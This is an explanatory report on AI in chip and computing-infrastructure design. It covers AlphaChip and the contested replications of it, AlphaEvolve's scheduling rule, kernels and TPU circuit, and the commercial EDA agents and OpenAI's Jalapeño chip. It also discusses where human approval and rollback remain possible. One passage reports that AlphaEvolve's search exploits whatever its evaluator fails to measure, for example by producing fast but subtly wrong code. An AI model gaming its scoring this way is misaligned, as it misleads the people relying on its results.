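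Suppose a wire connects three pins at (1,1), (4,5) and (6,2). The rectangle runs from 1 to 6 horizontally and from 1 to 5 vertically, so the estimate is 5 + 4 = 9. If the macro with the third pin moves so that the pin is at (3,2), the rectangle is only 3 wide and the estimate falls to 3 + 4 = 7. Moving that pin anywhere else inside the new rectangle would save nothing more, because the other two pins now set its size. (The formula in the Nature paper adds 1 to each side, which gives 11 and 9, but the saving is the same.)

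The move might still be bad, because every other pin on that macro moves with it, and some of their wires may get longer by more than 2. The software adds up the estimates for all the connections in the block, adjusting for how many pins each connection has. The total is quick to calculate, but it does not show which wires carry the signals that limit the chip's speed.

### What Google reported

Mirhoseini and colleagues compared their layouts of five TPU blocks with RePlAce's and with those human designers had made for the previous TPU. They reported that the method took under six hours to produce layouts "superior or comparable" to human ones on all key measures. They also said its layouts were already in a TPU that Google had sent for manufacture.

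The detailed results are good but more mixed than this summary suggests. On all five blocks, the slowest signal was less late than in the human layout, and on one block power use was 12% lower. But total lateness across all slow paths was higher on three of the five blocks, by 73% on one. Wire length was shorter on three blocks and very slightly longer on two. RePlAce often produced shorter wires, but three of its five layouts were too slow or too congested to use.

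In September 2024 the researchers published an addendum in Nature with more detail on the method. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, published alongside it, named the system AlphaChip and announced the release of a network already trained on 20 TPU blocks. It also reported that AlphaChip had provided layouts for the last three generations of TPU and for Axion, Google's general-purpose data centre processor. MediaTek, a large chip designer, had extended the method for its own chips.

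### The San Diego tests

Google released code for the method in January 2022. It provided two functions, which positioned the standard cells and scored the layout, only as compiled programs that outsiders could run but not read. Google also kept the TPU blocks private. Andrew Kahng, a chip-design professor at the University of California, San Diego, reverse-engineered the two functions with his team. In 2023, Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, reported his complaint that Google still had not released all the code and data needed to confirm its results.

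*Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) describes the team's first test, which used three open designs: a processor called Ariane with 133 macros, a four-core version of BlackParrot with 220, and MemPool Group with 324. The team prepared each design for a 45-nanometre and a 12-nanometre manufacturing process. They compared Google's code with simulated annealing, RePlAce, Nvidia's placer, a commercial placer from the EDA company Cadence, and layouts by human experts. The same commercial software then placed the standard cells and routed the wires for every layout, so the comparison was between the macro positions. Simulated annealing and the commercial placer generally did better than Google's method.

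The team also found that the code weighted congestion and density differently from the Nature paper. The paper gives each a weight of 0.01. The code used 0.5 for congestion and 1.0 for density, and Google engineers advised the team to use 0.5 for both. This is a large change if the terms are on the same scale in both versions. In one of Google's runs on Ariane, wire length would make up 88% of the total cost with the paper's weights, but 12% with the weights the engineers recommended.

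Google's researchers replied in November 2024 with *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024). Their main objection is that the team did no pre-training, which they compare to judging AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, by a version that has never seen a game. They also object that the team used 8 GPUs instead of 16 and 26 data-collecting processes instead of 512, and stopped training before the network had finished improving. They say that 45- and 12-nanometre designs are a poor test of a method built for 7 nanometres and below. They add that even this weakened version beat RePlAce, which failed to produce a layout in two of the six cases.

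Most of these objections were reasonable, and the San Diego team repeated the work to address them. In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which a journal accepted in December 2025 after peer review, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues started from Google's pre-trained network, used 256 data-collecting processes, trained for twice as long as recommended and added 7-nanometre designs. They kept to 8 GPUs, the number Google's researchers had recommended in a 2022 paper. On the one 7-nanometre design that Google has made public, the team's runs scored better than Google's published reference run, which is good evidence that they were using the software correctly.

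The table shows their results for an open 7-nanometre process. The first figure is the length of the finished wiring in metres, and the second is the total lateness of the slow signal paths in nanoseconds. Lower is better for both.

| Method | Ariane | BlackParrot | MemPool Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained by Google | 1.01 m; 105 ns | 8.88 m; 1,449 ns | 27.2 m; 629 ns |
| Simulated annealing | 0.89 m; 141 ns | 7.27 m; 425 ns | 26.9 m; 941 ns |
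| RePlAce | 0.92 m; 124 ns | 6.72 m; 590 ns | 26.2 m; 820 ns |
| Commercial placer | 0.84 m; 146 ns | 6.10 m; 240 ns | 23.3 m; 225 ns |
| Human experts | 1.18 m; 82 ns | 6.52 m; 357 ns | 24.6 m; 193 ns |

AlphaChip did fairly well on Ariane, the smallest design, where only the human layout had better timing. It did worst on BlackParrot. The commercial placer produced shorter wiring than the pre-trained AlphaChip in all nine combinations of design and process, and simulated annealing did so in seven. AlphaChip had better timing than annealing in six of the nine.

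Pre-training improved AlphaChip's results, as Google's researchers had said it would. It shortened the wiring on the 45-nanometre BlackParrot by 31%. On two of the larger 7-nanometre designs, AlphaChip produced a usable layout only when it was pre-trained. The 2023 test therefore understated what AlphaChip could do, although pre-training was not enough to put it ahead.

AlphaChip also needed far more computing. For the 45-nanometre BlackParrot, the team counts about 21,500 processor-hours for AlphaChip, 900 for simulated annealing and fewer than three for the commercial placer. At the cloud prices they quote, AlphaChip's run would cost about $2,100 and simulated annealing about $36. Either sum would matter little to a company building its own AI chips, so the quality of the layouts matters more than the cost of computing them.

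### Whether AlphaChip beats the alternatives

Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher at the EDA company Synopsys, made the broadest criticism. In *The False Dawn*, Markov (2023) argues that placing macros one at a time is a handicap because AlphaChip can't move a macro after placing it, while annealing can. He also argues that the coarse grid hurts AlphaChip by spreading small macros apart and lengthening the wires between them. He doubts the comparisons in the Nature paper because it tested only five blocks, gave little information about the human designers' skill or effort, and ran RePlAce on clustered netlists for which RePlAce was not intended.

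Markov also calls the six-hour claim misleading because it leaves out the 48 hours of pre-training. This seems to be one of his weaker points, because a company that pre-trains the network once and uses it on 25 blocks adds only about two hours per block.

His doubts about the reward are more serious. AlphaChip is trained only on the quick approximation, not on the timing or power use of the finished chip. The San Diego team took 30 of its good layouts of Ariane and checked whether the reward ranked them in the same order as the finished results. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the match was 0.40 for wire length, 0.32 for power and below 0.1 for both measures of timing. Goldie and colleagues answered a similar result from the first test by pointing out that machine learning often relies on weak approximations, and that the team had left out the worse layouts. That omission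 probably does lower the figures, because it is easier to tell a good layout from a bad one than to rank several good ones, but AlphaChip ultimately has to choose among good layouts.

The best evidence on Google's side is an internal trial that Goldie and colleagues describe from May 2020. Engineers ranked layouts of 20 TPU blocks without knowing which method had made them, and a panel of seven experts then reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial placer on 13 blocks, lost on 4 and tied on 3, and it beat another on 15, lost on 1 and tied on 4. It also produced the best layout more often than the human designers did. The comparison was well designed, but nobody outside Google can check it, and it used the commercial tools of 2020.

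Both sets of results could be right. Google trained its network on TPU blocks, and a new TPU block probably resembles them much more than BlackParrot does. Google's engineers also no longer run the method exactly as the Nature paper describes it, and now recommend a newer program, DREAMPlace, for positioning the standard cells. The San Diego team left that version out of its main results because it wanted to test the published claims. AlphaChip may therefore work better inside Google than any outside test has shown.

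Google could largely settle the matter by running the best version of AlphaChip on public designs and publishing the layouts for others to measure. Patrick Madden, another critic, told Communications of the ACM in 2024 that if AlphaChip worked as well as claimed, such results would earn Google a "ticker tape parade". Goldie and colleagues reply that they reported results on Ariane, that a follow-up paper used a public contest benchmark, and that no open designs exist for the most advanced manufacturing processes. They add that the San Diego team would not share some of the files needed to repeat its 2023 test, and that software licences forbid Goldie and colleagues to publish comparisons with commercial tools.

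These replies only partly answer the criticism. The Ariane results in the Nature paper compare AlphaChip with and without pre-training, and the paper's main table of rival methods covers only TPU blocks. The licences would not prevent a public comparison with simulated annealing or RePlAce. The San Diego team has since released its data and code, including 7-nanometre designs. As of November 2025, it knew of no successful outside reproduction of the Nature results, and Google does not seem to have published the missing comparison since. The evidence on public designs is therefore against the claim that AlphaChip beats the best alternatives, while the evidence on Google's own blocks favours AlphaChip but comes entirely from Google.

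### The inquiry and the lawsuit

In September 2023 Nature added a note to the paper saying that its editors were looking into the concerns. Kahng, who had reviewed the paper for Nature and written an article introducing it, retracted the article that month. According to Goldie and colleagues, the journal ran a second round of peer review, which ended in their favour in April 2024. They quote an editor's message that there was "little that actually needs correcting". Nature then published the addendum and removed its note. The outcome counts against the allegations of misconduct, but it doesn't show how AlphaChip would do on the later tests.

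The lawsuit concerns Satrajit Chatterjee, a senior engineering manager at Google whose work included evaluating the chip project. In an internal paper known as *Stronger Baselines*, Chatterjee and several colleagues concluded that a better version of simulated annealing beat the Nature method. A Google committee declined to publish the paper. Goldie and colleagues quote the committee as saying that the experiments did not support the conclusions. Google fired Chatterjee in March 2022, and he sued that May.

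Chatterjee's *Verified First Amended Complaint for Damages and Demand for Jury Trial* (2023) claims wrongful termination and a breach of the section of California's Labor Code that protects whistleblowers. Bloomberg's *Fired Google AI Engineer’s Whistleblower Lawsuit Moves Ahead* (2023) reported that a judge had tentatively refused to dismiss these claims. The ruling did not decide whether the allegations were true. Goldie and colleagues cite a Google investigator's statement that Chatterjee suspected fraud but admitted having no evidence of it. Even a final judgment might provide little evidence about chip layouts, since a court can find that a company punished an employee for raising a concern without finding that the concern was correct.

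Almost everyone in the dispute has a stake in it. Goldie and Mirhoseini led the work on AlphaChip and later founded the chip-design company Ricursive Intelligence. Kahng helped create RePlAce and supervised Markov's doctorate. Markov's employer sells competing tools, as his 2023 paper discloses. Goldie and colleagues say Markov also helped write *Stronger Baselines*. They accuse him of presenting it as independent evidence in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, the November 2024 version of his critique. By 2026 the publisher had attached an expression of concern to that article and was investigating its content and disclosures. The San Diego tests deserve more weight than these people's opinions because other researchers can rerun them. The San Diego team reports that outside researchers have already reproduced its annealing results.

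### Whether Google uses it

Google almost certainly uses AlphaChip. Goldie and colleagues report that finished chip designs included 10 of its layouts in TPU v5e in August 2020, 15 in TPU v5p in September 2021 and 25 in Trillium, the sixth-generation TPU, in October 2022. Axion used another seven. These are Google's own figures, but they are specific, and the Nature paper had already reported in 2021 that a TPU contained AlphaChip layouts. None of the San Diego results contradicts the figures.

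Markov suggests that Google might use inferior layouts to support its research claims. Goldie and colleagues call this absurd, since the TPU is a multi-billion-dollar project that matters far more to Google than a paper does. They also say they had to work for a long time to win the TPU team's trust, even after AlphaChip was beating human designers on the usual measures. Their account is more plausible, because engineers who answer for a chip's performance have little reason to accept worse layouts for years.

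But use in production is only weak evidence that AlphaChip is better than all other methods. The published counts do not show how many blocks each chip had, which other methods the engineers tried, or how often they rejected AlphaChip's layouts. If the engineers choose the best of several layouts for each block, AlphaChip could be worth running even if it produces the best layout for only some blocks. It might also be worth using because it saves designers' time. Google DeepMind reports that AlphaChip's layouts had shorter wires than the TPU design team's own in all three generations, but the San Diego tests suggest that annealing or a commercial placer might be harder to beat than human designers.

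### Control ends at tape-out

AlphaChip's role is close to advisory. Engineers choose the block's size, the positions of its outer connections and the density limit before the software starts. Afterwards, an EDA tool places the standard cells and measures the result, and the TPU team decides whether to use the layout. The team took a long time to trust AlphaChip, which suggests that this approval is more than a formality.

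Engineers can reject a layout for any reason, and AlphaChip has no way to prevent this. They can run it again, move some macros by hand, or use another placer. The San Diego results suggest that engineers could do without AlphaChip with little or no loss of quality. The human experts in those tests took less than 12 hours per design. If Google's claims are right, giving up AlphaChip would be harder, since Google's designers might again need months to lay out a modern TPU. They would also need to have kept up their skills while the software did a growing share of the work.

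This freedom lasts until tape-out, when the company releases the finished design to the factory. Just before tape-out, in a step called sign-off, the company makes its final checks that signals arrive on time and that the factory can make the layout. Once the factory has made a chip, nobody can move its macros. If the layout turns out to be poor, Google can run the chip more slowly, switch off a faulty part, or stop using it. A cooling plant can return to its old rules, but to fix a chip's layout Google has to prepare a new version of the design and pay the factory to make new chips.

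The danger is limited because a layout determines how fast the chip runs and how much power it uses but does not change the circuit's logic, unlike the change that AlphaEvolve, a Google coding agent, later proposed for a TPU. AlphaChip also does nothing once the layout is finished, so a bad layout does not get worse after tape-out.

Rejecting a layout may become impractical before tape-out, because changing the macro positions means placing the standard cells again, rerouting the wires and repeating the checks. An engineer who finds a weakness six months before the deadline can try several alternatives. With a week left, and each evaluation taking up to 72 hours, there may be time for only two, and the team may decide to accept the layout it has.

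## Code written by AlphaEvolve for Google's computing fleet

AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, can work on almost any program whose results a computer can score, whereas AlphaChip only arranges the components of a chip. Google has used AlphaEvolve to rewrite the rule that assigns work to its machines, some of the code that trains its Gemini models, and a circuit in the TPU. AlphaEvolve finishes its work before Google puts the results into service, while the AI in a cooling plant keeps choosing new settings as the plant runs.

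### How AlphaEvolve improves a program

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop for which an engineer must supply a working program and an evaluator. The program can be very crude, and comments in it mark the parts that AlphaEvolve may change. The evaluator is code that runs any version of the program and returns one or more scores, such as its running time.

AlphaEvolve picks an earlier version of the program from its database and puts it into a prompt for a language model, along with a few other versions for the model to draw on. The model replies with edits, each listing the lines to remove and their replacements. AlphaEvolve applies the edits, the evaluator scores the new version, and the database stores it with its score. Later rounds build on high-scoring versions, but the database also keeps some unusual ones, because a search that edits only the current best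 version can miss better ideas.

In 2025 the edits came from two Gemini 2.0 models, a fast one that supplied many ideas and a slower one that supplied fewer but better ones. A bad idea wastes only the time it takes to test, and engineers can put quick tests first so that they reject most bad ideas early. The evaluator is the weak point, because, as InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026) warns, the search will exploit anything the evaluator fails to measure, for instance by producing fast code that is subtly wrong.

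### The Borg scheduling rule

Every job submitted to Borg, Google's cluster manager, includes a request for processor time and memory. Once a machine runs out of either, it can't take another job, however much of the other it has left. Engineers call this leftover capacity stranded resources.

AlphaEvolve's rule gives each machine a score, and Borg favours the machine with the highest. If the job would take a share *c* of the machine's free processor capacity and a share *m* of its free memory, then

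score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m).

Suppose a job needs 4 processor cores and 16 gigabytes (GB) of memory, and three machines have room for it.

| Machine | Free before | c | m | Score | Free afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 cores, 64 GB | 1.00 | 0.25 | −5.5 | 0 cores, 48 GB |
| B | 8 cores, 32 GB | 0.50 | 0.50 | −3.0 | 4 cores, 16 GB |
| C | 16 cores, 64 GB | 0.25 | 0.25 | −2.5 | 12 cores, 48 GB |

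On machine A, the job would use up the last cores and strand 48 GB of memory until another job finished. The rule gives A a low score because the last two terms, which add up to 2 when the shares are equal, grow quickly as the shares move apart. The first two terms lower the score of a machine that the job would nearly fill, so C scores higher than B.

AlphaEvolve started from the rule Borg already used. Its evaluator simulated Google's data centres by replaying past workloads. The team then tested the new rule on recent workloads that the search had not used, found that it beat the existing rule, and rolled it out to the whole fleet. Novikov and colleagues report that it recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), adds that the rule had by then been in production for over a year.

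The 0.7% is Google's own figure, and Novikov and colleagues do not explain how they separated the rule's effect from other changes in the fleet. They do report that measurements after the rollout agreed with the simulator. *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026), a survey, compares AlphaEvolve with four similar projects that also relied on simulators or other test software, and of the five, only AlphaEvolve has a reported production deployment.

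The white paper credits four people with reviewing the scheduling work, including Amin Vahdat, who heads Google's AI infrastructure, but does not identify who approved the rollout. Borg provides another safeguard by ruling out every machine that cannot run a job before the new rule ranks the rest. A bad rule could waste a lot of capacity, but it could not send a job to a machine without room for it.

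### Faster code for training Gemini

Training a language model consists largely of multiplying matrices, which are large grids of numbers. The matrices don't fit in a chip's fastest memory, so a small, specialised program called a kernel cuts them into tiles and multiplies those. If the tiles are too small, the chip spends its time moving data, and if they are too big, they don't fit in that memory. The best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices and the details of the chip. Engineers can test many sizes for every new shape, which interrupts research, or they can write a rule that picks the size.

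AlphaEvolve rewrote this rule for a kernel used to train Gemini. The team collected matrix shapes from the kernel's real users, used half the shapes to guide the search, and kept the other half to test the result. The evaluator timed each version on real TPUs. With the new rule, the kernel ran 23% faster on average than with the one Google's experts had written, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel had taken about a twentieth of the training time.

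The saving in engineers' time is less certain. Novikov and colleagues write that AlphaEvolve reduced the work from several months to days, but the announcement gives the reduction as weeks to days.

This change was fairly safe to deploy because the rule decides only how to divide the multiplication, so a poor choice of tiles would slow training but not change the mathematical operation. AlphaEvolve took on a riskier task with FlashAttention, a widely used kernel for the part of a model that relates words to one another. It directly edited instructions that a compiler (the software that translates programs for the machine) had generated and that people rarely touch. The team compared every version with the original on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. The kernel ran 32% faster in a setup for running a finished model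 rather than training one. Novikov and colleagues do not report deploying it.

### A simpler TPU circuit

Google also gave AlphaEvolve an already heavily optimised arithmetic circuit from the TPU's matrix multiplication unit. Chip designers describe circuits in Verilog, a language that looks much like ordinary code. AlphaEvolve had to rewrite the description so that the circuit used less area and power but still did the same job.

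AlphaEvolve found some bits that the circuit didn't need. If a circuit adds two whole numbers between 0 and 100, for instance, the sum never exceeds 200, which fits in 8 bits, so a ninth bit would waste space and power.

An error could have made the chip compute wrong answers, and nobody can edit a circuit after tape-out, so TPU designers checked the change. The white paper names four people who verified it. Google then included the change in a forthcoming TPU. Novikov and colleagues give no figure for the area or power saved. They also acknowledge that the synthesis tools, which turn Verilog into logic gates later in the process, independently made the same improvement, so the finished chip might have been no different without AlphaEvolve.

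Google has since made stronger claims about this work. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025), in *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*, credit AlphaEvolve with speeding up TPU design by finding more efficient circuits. In Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a May update, chief scientist Jeff Dean describes a circuit design "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went straight into the next TPUs. Dean may have meant a newer circuit. If he meant the same one, "counterintuitive" doesn't fit well, because the change removed spare bits that standard tools also found. The update also calls AlphaEvolve a regular tool for TPU design, again without measurements.

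### A written rule compared with a running network

Google could have used deep reinforcement learning to train a neural network to choose machines for Borg. Novikov and colleagues preferred AlphaEvolve's rule because it performed better and because engineers could understand it, debug it and predict what it would do. They publish no results for the network, so readers can't check the claim about performance. The other reasons are easy to check because the rule is simple enough to work out a machine's score with a pocket calculator. Reading the published version closely also shows that it would divide by zero if a job asked for no memory.

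Nobody could check the neural networks in the Trane cooling trials that way. They were also retrained every day, so a test from the month before had been run on a partly different controller, whereas the Borg rule stays the same until someone changes it.

The rule is also easy to remove. AlphaEvolve plays no part in running Borg and can't block the change, and Google had already used the previous rule across the whole fleet. Going back would lose about 0.7% of capacity, which would matter more if Google had filled that capacity with work it didn't want to drop. Borg already placed jobs without human approval under the old rule, so the work that passed to AI was writing the rule.

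Compilers allow a more direct comparison, because Google already used a neural network for the same task as AlphaEvolve's code. In *Magellan*, Chen, Novikov and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to write a rule for inlining, in which a compiler replaces a call to a function with a copy of the function's code. Good inlining choices can make the finished program smaller. Across more than ten of Google's production programs, the new rule reduced size by an average of 8.79%, against 8.52% for the network. The network was about two years old, so a newly trained one might have done better, but the result suggests that a readable rule need not perform worse than a neural network. Existing compiler code checks whether each inlining is allowed before applying the rule, so a bad rule could make a program bigger but not incorrect.

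The new rule has 143 lines, while the hand-written one has 2,115. Chen and colleagues caution that their rule is meant only to make programs smaller, and that one that also had to make them fast might be longer.

An engineer reading the Borg formula can see that it prefers a balanced fit, but only the simulator shows that its four terms suit Google's jobs better than some other four. If the mix of jobs changes, the rule could become a poor fit even though its code still looks right. Mamatha Ananda, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem in *AI-PROPELLER*, where they used AlphaEvolve to improve how a program's instructions are arranged in memory. They trained the method on Clang, a compiler. It made Clang up to 1.6% faster but didn't improve Google Search until the team tuned it separately. Search then gained 0.23% over the method already in production. The inlining rule was less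 sensitive to change, with similar savings on versions of one program from four consecutive months.

### Uses reported in 2026

According to Google DeepMind's May update, AlphaEvolve also helped find better rules for what to discard from a cache, a small store of fast memory, in two days instead of months. The update also credits it with a 20% cut in write amplification in Spanner, Google's large distributed database. Write amplification is the ratio of data the database physically writes to data it was asked to store, so a lower ratio means less data is written to disk.

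The update also credits AlphaEvolve with ideas that cut the storage software takes up by nearly 9%. This is probably the inlining result. If so, the 9% is measured against the standard hand-written rule, and where Google already used its neural network, the new rule saved only about another 0.3 percentage points.

Google made AlphaEvolve available to all its cloud customers in July 2026. Customers run the evaluator on their own computers and send back only the scores (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*), so they define success and decide what to deploy. Dmitrii Batkovich of JetBrains, which makes programming tools, said that engineers "still own the benchmark, review, and release decision."

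Some customers have applied AlphaEvolve to their computing infrastructure. Oak Ridge National Laboratory used it to write faster GPU kernels on Frontier, one of the world's largest supercomputers. The laboratory called the work an encouraging first step but gave no speed-up figure. Kuro Games reported substantial gains on some of its servers, also without figures. Pebble used it to make a 56% cut in the error of a model that predicts how fast GPUs will answer requests. The predictions help engineers choose settings.

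The payments company Klarna reported doubling the speed of one of its biggest training pipelines. That is far more than Google's 1%, probably in part because Google's figure comes from improving a single kernel that experts had already tuned. Klarna's search went through nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks and found what its engineers called "deep architectural rewrites no engineer would have tried". Such changes must be much harder to review than a formula with four terms. InfoQ notes that all the customers' figures come from Google or the customers, with no independent benchmarks.

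### Gemini speeding up Gemini's training

Gemini models wrote the tiling rule that Google now uses to train Gemini. The rule makes later Gemini models slightly cheaper to train, and one of those models might find further savings.

So far the measured effect is small. A 1% cut in training time shortens a 100-day run by one day. If each new model found another 1%, ten rounds would shorten training by just under 10%, and Novikov and colleagues, who call the gains moderate, expect each round to take months. In an interview reported by 张 in *谷歌AI基建主管谈*, Vahdat said that Google has to double the number of tokens (the pieces of text that models produce) it can serve about every six months. He thinks software improvements contribute at least as much to this as hardware. Serving a model is different from training one, but 1% is tiny compared with that growth.

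The 1% saving also doesn't show that the loop is speeding up. The loop would speed up only if the savings produced models that were better at finding further savings. Stronger models do seem to get more out of AlphaEvolve. When Chen and colleagues tried to make programs faster rather than smaller, Gemini 2.5 Pro stalled at 2.4% worse than the hand-written rule. The newer Gemini 3 Pro also failed to beat the rule from scratch, but succeeded when it started from the older model's best attempt. But Gemini 3 Pro is better than its predecessor for many reasons, and a slightly shorter training run can hardly be an important one.

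Google repeated the 1% figure in December 2025 and gave no newer one for Gemini's training in its May 2026 update, so the public evidence covers only one pass through the loop. People did much of the work in that pass by choosing the kernel, arranging for the matrix shapes to be collected and setting up the tests. With a few more months, engineers might have found a similar rule themselves. People can still stop the loop by declining to use the next rule AlphaEvolve writes.

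## AI agents in commercial chip design

AlphaChip and AlphaEvolve each handle a narrow part of chip design inside Google. In 2026, EDA vendors began offering agents that carry out many steps in a row, and OpenAI unveiled Jalapeño, an AI chip that its own models helped design.

### From specification to tape-out

A chip project begins with a specification of what the chip must do. A very simple one might describe a circuit that adds two whole numbers between 0 and 255 and gives a result in the same range. The specification for an AI chip covers its number formats, memory, network links and power. People still seem to make most of these choices, and agents start from the specification that people write.

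Engineers then write the circuit code, known as RTL (register-transfer level), which describes how data moves between the chip's registers at each clock tick. RTL is written in languages such as Verilog, so language models can write it too. Cadence, one of the three big EDA companies along with Synopsys and Siemens, launched an agent called ChipStack in February 2026. According to the newsletter Silicon Press, ChipStack coordinates several "virtual engineers" that turn a specification into RTL, a test plan and tests, then run the tests and repair the code.

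During verification, engineers use a program called a testbench to simulate the circuit and compare its outputs with the right answers. A large chip has too many possible inputs to test them all, so engineers list the situations that matter, such as adding two zeros or getting a sum above 255, and measure the share that the tests have reached, called coverage. Synopsys (2026) describes reaching the coverage target as one of the biggest bottlenecks in verification, and has built its most ambitious agent for this task.

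Physical layout turns the RTL into logic gates, positions them and connects them with wires. Machine learning has been used for longer at this stage, in systems such as AlphaChip and Cadence's Cerebrus, which uses reinforcement learning to search for better ways to implement a design.

At sign-off, conventional tools calculate whether the finished layout will work. If the clock ticks every nanosecond and a signal takes 1.05 nanoseconds to pass through the adder, the timing tool adds up the delays and reports a failure, whether a person or an agent designed the circuit. Once the design passes, people at the company still seem to decide whether to tape out and pay the factory.

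### What OpenAI's models did on Jalapeño

OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom unveiled Jalapeño, a chip for inference (running finished models rather than training them), in June 2026. OpenAI (2026) wrote that it had designed the chip from scratch. Broadcom handled the silicon implementation, which normally includes the physical layout, and provided networking technology. Celestica, an electronics manufacturer, worked on the boards and racks. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) similarly describes the division of work, with the core design done at OpenAI.

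The June announcement said only that OpenAI's models had sped up "parts of the design and optimization process". In August, OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reported that the models had explored different ways to implement the design, shortened the cycle of designing, measuring and verifying, and optimised the arithmetic circuits.

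OpenAI's engineers gave some figures that month at Hot Chips, an annual chip conference. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that AI made the matrix unit 10% smaller than a human baseline. It also reports a 56% gain on a circuit that multiplies 16-bit numbers, without specifying whether the gain was in power, speed or area. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), a detailed analysis of the chip, adds an 8% cut in the area of the SIMD units, which apply one operation to many numbers at once.

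These savings apply only to parts of the chip. If, hypothetically, the matrix units took up 40% of the area and the SIMD units 10%, the two savings together would free about 5% of the chip. That would still be useful, because Jalapeño's main die is already about as large as the factory's equipment can print in one piece, according to Shan and colleagues. The team could therefore add computing power only by making something else smaller.

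In October 2025, shortly before tape-out, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he did not think any of the models' optimisations were beyond human designers. In *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations*, he describes giving the models components that people had already optimised and letting them search for improvements. OpenAI's experts recognised ideas from their own to-do lists, but said they would have needed another month to get to them.

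Engineers remained responsible for much of the rest. The architecture reflects what OpenAI's staff knew about how language models use memory and networks. OpenAI has also advertised for people to check its chips. The advertisement, *Design Verification Engineer*, offers up to $445,000 a year and asks for experience with standard simulators such as Synopsys's VCS and Siemens's Questa. OpenAI would have little reason to pay that much if its agents could verify a chip by themselves.

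### When the nine months began

In the summary of its June announcement, OpenAI said Jalapeño took nine months from design to production, but in the main text it said nine months from initial design to tape-out. Only the second can be right, because OpenAI still had only engineering samples in August, and Shan and colleagues expected production to increase gradually during 2027.

"Initial design" is also vague. At Hot Chips, the engineers counted from the first RTL, which came after the team had chosen an architecture. The table compares three possible starting points, using the November 2025 tape-out date that Shan and colleagues give. The first RTL date is calculated by counting back nine months from then.

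| Starting point | Date | Time to tape-out |
|---|---|---|
| First hiring for the team | Mid-2024 | About 16 months |
| Architecture concept | Late 2024 | About a year |
| First RTL | Early 2025 | About 9 months |

OpenAI believes that nine months is the fastest development cycle ever for an advanced high-performance chip, and Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* also calls it a record. The claim is hard to check because companies may start counting at different stages. But Shan and colleagues call even the 16 months from the first hiring extremely fast, and this was OpenAI's first chip.

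Shan and colleagues take the schedule as evidence that AI speeds up chip design, but the evidence is rather weak because nobody built the same chip without AI. They also mention heavy spending, pragmatic decisions and an unusually strong team, and OpenAI itself gives part of the credit to Broadcom's expertise. When the companies announced the chip, Tom's Hardware found it unclear whether they had used AI extensively to develop it. OpenAI's team used XLS, a language that lets engineers describe a circuit at a higher level than Verilog and has software generate the detailed code. This probably helped the team make major changes up to the day it froze the RTL. Brockman's remark suggests that the optimisation work saved about a month. Faster verification may have saved more, but OpenAI has not said how much.

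The design changed again after the November 2025 tape-out. By August, a revised chip with about 25% better performance per watt was already in the factory.

### What the EDA companies mean by autonomous

In July 2026 Synopsys demonstrated what it called a fully autonomous verification agent. The agent reads the specification, the design, any existing tests and the engineers' instructions, and breaks the goal into tasks. Specialised agents then write a test plan, run the tests, trace the cause of each failure and repeat the process until coverage is high enough. "Autonomous" here means that people set the goal and the agent can then work towards it for a long time without a person approving each step.

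Synopsys claims that the agent reaches validated RTL up to 50 times faster than "traditional verification workflows", with 20% more coverage. It doesn't specify the chip, team size or starting level of coverage. The 20% could be relative or in percentage points, so coverage that started at 75% could rise to either 90% or 95%. Customers were still evaluating the agent when Synopsys published the figures.

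A day later, Synopsys (2026) announced two agent workflows that it had developed with Microsoft and that the chip company AMD was using. In initial results, the workflow that finds and fixes bugs reduced the time per cycle by up to 40%. That is a best case, but it is easier to believe than a 50-fold gain.

Synopsys has its own scale of autonomy, which is easy to confuse with Google's. According to I-Connect007, a single agent carries out one step at L2, several agents handle complex actions at L3, the system adjusts the whole workflow and learns from it at L4, and it makes decisions autonomously at L5. These levels mostly reflect how complicated the work is, rather than who approves and carries out a change, as Google's do, so an agent could reach L4 and still need an engineer to approve everything it produces. All About Circuits described Synopsys's agents as assisting engineers with design,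 verification and implementation.

Two further Synopsys products were still mostly plans in late 2026. In *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*, Downing (2026) reports that Autopilot has seven specialised agents that work alongside a customer's own models and agents, and that Synopsys planned a general release by the end of the year. In *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design*, Uko (2026) describes a specialised model that will operate EDA tools for engineers.

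Cadence uses the word "agent" more broadly. Its ChipStack writes, tests and repairs designs, so it takes over more of an engineer's job than an agent that only verifies them. In June the company announced what it called the industry's first fully autonomous virtual engineer, according to Design & Reuse's *Cadence Unveils Industry’s First Fully Autonomous Virtual Engineer for Chip Design*. A month later it added AuraStack, completing a set of agents that covers everything from the silicon to the whole electronic system.

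Siemens puts more emphasis on running the tools correctly. All About Industries' *When AI No Longer Just Assists but Controls EDA Workflows* explains why the company built a specialised agent, Fuse, instead of using a general one. Public training data contains little of the practical knowledge needed to configure chip-design tools, and the work often runs on secure local clusters with old scheduling software. A general agent may also lose track of its task when it has to use a long series of tools. Burke (2026), in *Synopsys, Cadence, and Siemens Take Agentic Chip Design Autonomous at DAC*, reports that Siemens has since added agents that verify their own work.

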